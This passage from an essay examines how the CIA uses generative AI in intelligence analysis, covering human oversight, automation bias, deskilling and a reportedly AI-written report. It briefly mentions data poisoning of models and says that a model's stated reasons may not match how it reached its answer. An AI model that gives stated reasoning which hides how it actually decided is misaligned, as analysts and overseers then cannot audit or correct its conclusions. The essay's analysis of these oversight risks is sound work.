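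The way people and models interact also affects how varied the ideas are. In *Partnering with Generative AI* (2025), people who revised their ideas after a model asked them questions ended up with a more diverse set than they started with. A model that made suggestions narrowed the range when people looked for new uses for objects, but not when they invented products. Huang and colleagues cite a related finding by Qin and colleagues that writers converge on a model's suggestions if they consult it before thinking for themselves, but not if they consult it afterwards. Together, the two studies of timing suggest that analysts should write down their own explanations, then ask the model for more, and only then choose.

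All of this is indirect evidence about intelligence work. The experiments dealt with products, stories and everyday objects, where a judge can rate an idea within minutes and no adversary is trying to deceive anyone. They measured the number, variety and quality of people's ideas. None tested whether a false statement of fact can lead an expert to a correct line of thought, which is the boldest part of Mulchandani's claim. This surely happens sometimes, but nobody seems to have measured how often it does, or how often the false statement just misleads the expert.

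### A friend who sounds sober

The comparison misleads in one important respect, because a language model's errors read just like its accurate statements. A drunk friend slurs, repeats himself and loses his thread, so the people around him know how much to believe. When Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation, one answered "Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning", a plausible title for a computer scientist in that field. All three chatbots gave the wrong title and the wrong date.

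Chatbots also mix errors with correct statements. *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, by the British fact-checking charity Full Fact, describes a test in which staff put the same 22 questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks. Many answers were accurate, but chatbots sometimes presented outdated information as current, and several gave rules that apply in one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied everywhere. Such answers sound more competent than a drunk friend's, and readers who have found a chatbot right nine times are likely to stop checking.

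Mulchandani could reply that this is why he chose the image. Analysts should be suspicious even when the model's tone gives them no reason to be, and picturing a drunk may help. The image is memorable and probably useful as advice about attitude, but it asks readers to keep doubting prose that gives them no cue to doubt it, and trained professionals fail at this. Hale (2026) reported on the technology site TechRadar that KPMG, one of the world's largest accounting and consulting firms, had published a study of AI that was full of hallucinations.

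## Why he kept the human analyst in charge

In the May 2024 interview, Bajak said generative AI was about as sophisticated as an elementary school student, while intelligence work means seeing through an adversary's deception, and asked Mulchandani how the two fit together. Mulchandani replied that "the human analyst has primacy". He said the CIA employed the world's leading experts in their fields, and that it often takes "a huge amount of human judgment" to weigh new information and the people who provide it. "We don't have machines replicate any of that," he said. He wanted a co-pilot that would help these experts think of ideas and work faster, and was "not looking for computers to do the jobs of domain experts".

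This was a statement of policy, not a claim that machines could never judge a source, so better models don't automatically prove him wrong. The policy makes sense for spies because the officer who runs an informant may know that the informant has debts, or has quarrelled with the minister he claims to quote. Much of this never gets into the written report, and a model that reads only the report can't allow for it. The case is weaker for public material, where software may well be better than a tired analyst at noticing that five newspapers copied the same press release.

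Mulchandani demanded that analysts explain their data and conclusions "with full certainty". The certainty applies to the explanation, so an analyst who puts the chance of a coup at only 60% can meet this standard if she knows exactly which reports led her to that figure. He added that "our tradecraft has not changed", and that the CIA had to be "very deterministic" about how it used these algorithms, because "wielded incorrectly, they can really hurt you". He presumably meant that the agency should decide in advance what the software may do, since the models themselves are probabilistic.

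### Three ways to answer one question

Suppose a Treasury official asks the CIA whether a foreign government will devalue its currency within a month.

When the software is a co-pilot, the analyst runs the inquiry. She asks it to summarise the local financial press and to suggest reasons she may have missed for a devaluation. She then reads the important articles herself, decides how far to trust an informant at the central bank, settles on a probability and writes the answer.

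With a human in the loop, the software can collect the reports, choose a probability and draft the answer, but an analyst must check and approve the draft before it goes to the Treasury. With full automation, the software sends the answer straight there, and an analyst sees it afterwards, if at all.

Mulchandani asked for a co-pilot, which requires the analyst to form her own view first. A human in the loop can instead start from the software's output and look for errors. The two are easy to confuse because both put a person between the software and the Treasury. "Human in the loop" is a long-established engineering term, which Lakshmi Raman, the CIA's AI chief, used in a 2025 speech.

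### What the analytic standards require

Intelligence Community Directive 203 sets the standards for American intelligence analysis. The 2015 version requires analysis to be objective, independent of political considerations, timely and based on all available sources. It also lists nine tradecraft standards. Analysts must describe the quality of their sources, explain how uncertain they are and why, distinguish reported information from their own assumptions and judgements, and consider alternatives. They must argue clearly and logically and say whether a judgement has changed since earlier reports. The other three standards cover relevance to the reader, accuracy, and the use of charts and maps. The directive also assigns probability ranges to terms such as "likely", which means 55–80%.

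Under these rules, when the analyst tells the Treasury that a devaluation is likely, she also has to say, for example, that the judgement rests mainly on one official with good access, that it assumes a foreign loan will fall through, and that the government might impose currency controls instead.

A language model can write all of these sentences, but they may not describe how it reached its answer. It may write "likely" because that word usually follows such evidence, and it may list an alternative that had no effect on the conclusion. Ujasusi Blog's *CIA's First Fully AI-Written Intelligence Report* (2026) argues that such opaque reasoning conflicts with the directive, which it reads as requiring traceable sourcing, confidence levels and alternative hypotheses. The worry is fair, but human reasoning is opaque too, and analysts can present a hunch as a reasoned judgment. The software is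 easier to examine in one respect, because a supervisor can remove one source, run the model again and see whether the answer changes. That test is impossible with an analyst who has already read the source.

The Cipher Brief's *After the Intelligence Cycle* is more optimistic. It argues that the alternatives an analyst considered and the biases she accounted for are usually missing from her final document, but that with well-designed AI tools she could record each step in a searchable log that others could audit. Such a log would meet Mulchandani's demand for explanation very well if it recorded what the analyst did, but less well if it recorded the model's stated reasons, which may not match the calculation that produced the answer.

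Another question is who answers for a mistake. In *AI and expertise*, Martin, a counterintelligence analyst writing under a pen name, describes intelligence as a delegation in which decision-makers hand over their "senses and sense-making" to people who can collect and process what they cannot. An analyst who uses AI delegates part of that work again. The Treasury official can question her about the weak points and remember next year that she was wrong, but if she only approved an AI's draft, she may have little to say in answer.

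Keeping people in charge does not guarantee that they meet the standards. In February 2026 the CIA (2026) announced that its director, John Ratcliffe, had ordered the retraction or substantive revision of 19 intelligence products from the past decade. A presidential advisory board had reviewed hundreds of reports and found that these 19 fell short on tradecraft and on independence from politics. An internal review under the deputy director, Michael Ellis, reached the same conclusion. Ratcliffe had also vowed to root out an alleged left-wing tilt in the intelligence community, so the retractions may have been partly political, but in either case people caused the problem without a language model.

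### Can an analyst check a summary?

Mulchandani put analysts in charge, but his favourite use of the technology was summarising material that they would never read in full. The main objection to his position is that analysts can't tell from citations what a summary left out.

In a hypothetical case, a model condenses 200 articles into 20 statements, and each article takes three minutes to read. Reading everything would take ten hours. Checking each statement against one article would take one hour, but it would only catch misstatements. To be sure that nothing important is missing, the analyst would have to read all 200 articles, so the software would save her no time.

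She could instead read a random sample of 20 articles, again in one hour. If the summary left out five important articles, the chance that her sample contains at least one of them is

1 − (180/200 × 179/199 × 178/198 × 177/197 × 176/196) ≈ 0.41

If it left out only one, the chance is 10%. So sampling is a reasonable way to find out whether a tool regularly drops important material, but it will probably miss the single report that matters today.

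Mulchandani would reply that summaries only point analysts to the originals. Before the software arrived, no analyst was reading all 200 articles. She skimmed some and ignored the rest, which also left gaps, so a summary may well be an improvement. But thousands of users of one tool may all miss the same thing, whereas analysts who skim for themselves miss different things.

The problem grows with the volume of data. According to The Cipher Brief's *AI Is Speeding Up Intelligence but Not the System Around It*, the National Security Agency uses software that identifies speakers and translates more than 90 languages to help analysts sort through millions of intercepted communications and concentrate on the relevant fraction. People make the judgements about that fraction, which has largely been selected by software.

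An adversary can exploit this. In an interview with Federal News Network, Raman named data poisoning, in which attackers plant malicious material in a model's training data, as one of the CIA's biggest concerns. She said the agency was monitoring its models' output as well as the usual points of access to them, and training officers to notice changes in the output's quality. That is sensible, but officers may not notice a poisoned model that leaves out one topic and otherwise writes good summaries.

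### When the reviewer stops reviewing

People who trust software may miss its mistakes even when they are in plain sight. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, tested this on 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all taken a course on using AI. The doctors diagnosed six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT. For half of the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in the advice on three cases. Those doctors scored about 73%, against about 85% for the doctors whose advice was sound. The experiment had no group without AI, so it doesn't show whether doctors would do better alone. It does suggest that training and professional expertise are not enough to protect people from bad advice.

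Trust can also increase as the software improves. Fabrizio Dell'Acqua of Harvard found in a 2022 experiment that recruiters with a high-quality AI grew careless and let it take over. To use invented numbers again, suppose a model gets 10% of its statements wrong and a wary analyst catches 80% of the errors, so errors in 2% of the statements get through. If a better model gets only 4% wrong but the analyst relaxes and catches just 40% of the errors, 2.4% get through, which is slightly worse.

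Skeptics in the intelligence world also fear that analysts will come to rely on the tool and lose the ability to work without it. Medicine offers some evidence of this. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, looked at colonoscopies that doctors in Poland performed without AI, before and after their clinics introduced it for other examinations. The share in which doctors found a precancerous growth fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The study was not a randomised trial, so something else that changed at the same time may explain the drop. The finding matters for the CIA because Mulchandani's arrangement depends on experts who could do the job themselves. An analyst who has never had to read a pile of raw reports may not recognise a bad summary.

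*Quiet Cognitive Coup of GenAI* (2026), an article in the CIA's journal, explains why generative AI may affect analysts more than earlier technologies did. New sensors and faster computers gave analysts more to work with, but the analysts still did the reasoning. A language model takes part in the reasoning itself by suggesting hypotheses, finding patterns and building narratives. This seriously challenges Mulchandani's claim that tradecraft had not changed. The article is less convincing when it claims that AI cannot think and cites a language model's answer when asked whether it can reason. A model's description of itself is poor evidence, and models have since produced new mathematical proofs. The concern about analysts would remain even if the models reasoned very well, because people would then have even less incentive to practise reasoning themselves.

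An agency could measure the problem by planting errors in summaries and counting how many its analysts catch. It could also have analysts write down an initial view before they see the software's output, as the experiments on brainstorming suggest. The CIA has not publicly said that it does either.

### From summaries to key judgements

The CIA has considerably expanded its use of generative AI since Mulchandani's interview. In April 2025 Raman told a summit at Vanderbilt University that the agency was already using it on its top-secret systems. The Washington Times (2025) quotes her as saying that it helped analysts with summarisation, search and "generating counter-assumptions to their arguments". That last use is close to the co-pilot Mulchandani had described, since the analyst forms an argument before using the software to challenge it.

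In the same speech Raman said, "We understand when it's important to have a human in the loop". Vanderbilt University's *AI is a strategic necessity in modern intelligence work, national security* (2025) also reports that the aim was to keep AI in line with the agency's mission, the law and the intelligence community's standards. The word "when" allows for tasks that need no human check. This is reasonable for sorting files, but Raman did not say which tasks need a check and which do not. Two months later she called AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks on their own, an exciting trend, though FedScoop's *The most exciting AI trend for the CIA* (2025) notes that she did not go as far as linking them to intelligence missions.

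On 9 April 2026, Ellis said that every CIA analytic platform would have AI "co-workers" within a couple of years, and that officers would manage teams of AI agents within a decade. The co-workers would help draft key judgements, edit for clarity and compare drafts with tradecraft standards. "It won't do the thinking for our analysts", he said, according to Defense One.

That assurance is hard to reconcile with the first item on his list. Key judgements are the short conclusions at the top of an assessment, and a busy policymaker may read nothing else. Whoever drafts them chooses what to emphasise and how confident to sound. Ellis's description fits two arrangements. An analyst who has already reached her conclusions can safely let software tidy the wording. But if the software writes the first version from the raw reports, she becomes the reviewer in the loop, with the weaknesses that the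 doctors showed.

Checking drafts against the standards is a safer job for software, up to a point. A program can detect that a draft names no alternative or uses "likely" without explaining why, but judging whether the alternative was serious or the informant is credible is much harder for it.

### The first AI-generated report

Ellis also disclosed that the CIA had used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time. News outlets described this differently. Defense One wrote only that the agency had used AI to generate the report. Politico's story, which the blog Simple News Channel reposted, called it the agency's "first-ever autonomous intelligence report". Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) went furthest, saying it was written "without human involvement".

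None of them quotes Ellis on what people did. Somebody at the CIA presumably chose the subject, gave the system its material and decided whether to send the report out, any of which would count as human involvement. Ujasusi Blog says that no analyst led the production and that people reviewed such work afterwards, but it gives no source for either claim. It is therefore unclear whether the report was fully automated or someone approved a draft.

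Legaltech Monitor's *The Silent Revolution* (2026), a blog post by someone who heard the speech, calls the AI's report a milestone for the Directorate of Operations, the part of the CIA that runs spies. That directorate mostly reports what its sources have said and leaves assessments to the analysts. If the blogger is right, the AI may have written up information without judging what it meant, which would be a much smaller step than the headlines suggested. But if the software also had to assess how reliable the source was, that would still involve the work Mulchandani most wanted to reserve for people.

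In the same post, the blogger writes that the human in the loop is becoming a human "on the loop", an officer who supervises a team of agents and steps in when something looks wrong. The blogger's phrase fits Ellis's plan for the next decade. An officer with ten agents can't approve every step they take, so she has to rely on the agents or other software to alert her when she should check their work.

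### What has stayed and what has moved

The CIA's leaders still say that people decide. Ellis promised that "human beings are the ones making key decisions", and Ratcliffe told an Amazon Web Services conference on 30 June 2026 that "only people can decide which path to follow". Mulchandani's view was consistent with both statements, but he also wanted analysts to weigh the information and its sources. Both statements could still be true if software did that weighing and a person made only the final decision.

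The agency's attitude to risk has changed more openly. Ratcliffe (2026), in *Director Ratcliffe Delivers Remarks at Amazon web services summit*, said the agency would not "make perfect the enemy of good" but would take "smart risks, experiment, and course correct as we go". He said advisers to the president had likened the most advanced models to "digital nuclear weapons", and he took this as a reason to move faster. This does not strictly contradict "full certainty", since an agency can take risks with a new tool and still insist on careful sourcing in what it publishes. But the agency can correct course only if someone notices the error, and an intelligence assessment may not be proved wrong for years, if ever.

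Some of the pressure comes from the people who read intelligence. The Cipher Brief's *Case for Analytic Tradecraft Reform* argues that the intelligence community supplies a rapidly shrinking share of the information that reaches decision-makers, and calls for modernising tradecraft while reaffirming its core principles. Schlickenmaier, a former senior CIA analyst, warns in *Software-Defined Intelligence* that without change the community could become obsolete before it realises. *Emergent Intelligence* (2025), published in the CIA's journal, proposes that collection, analysis and distribution happen at the same time. This would make intelligence faster, but a human check requires the work to pause until someone has read it. The slower, more careful analysts Mulchandani defended may lose readers to a faster source that is wrong more often.

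Mulchandani appears to have published nothing on these plans since he left the CIA. The HumanX conference listed him for a session on AI policy and a round table on military AI in April 2026, two days before Ellis spoke, but its page includes no remarks by him. According to Ujasusi Blog, his "crazy, drunk friend" comparison is in tension with a report that a machine wrote. Whether the two conflict depends on what the analysts did with the draft, which the CIA hasn't disclosed.
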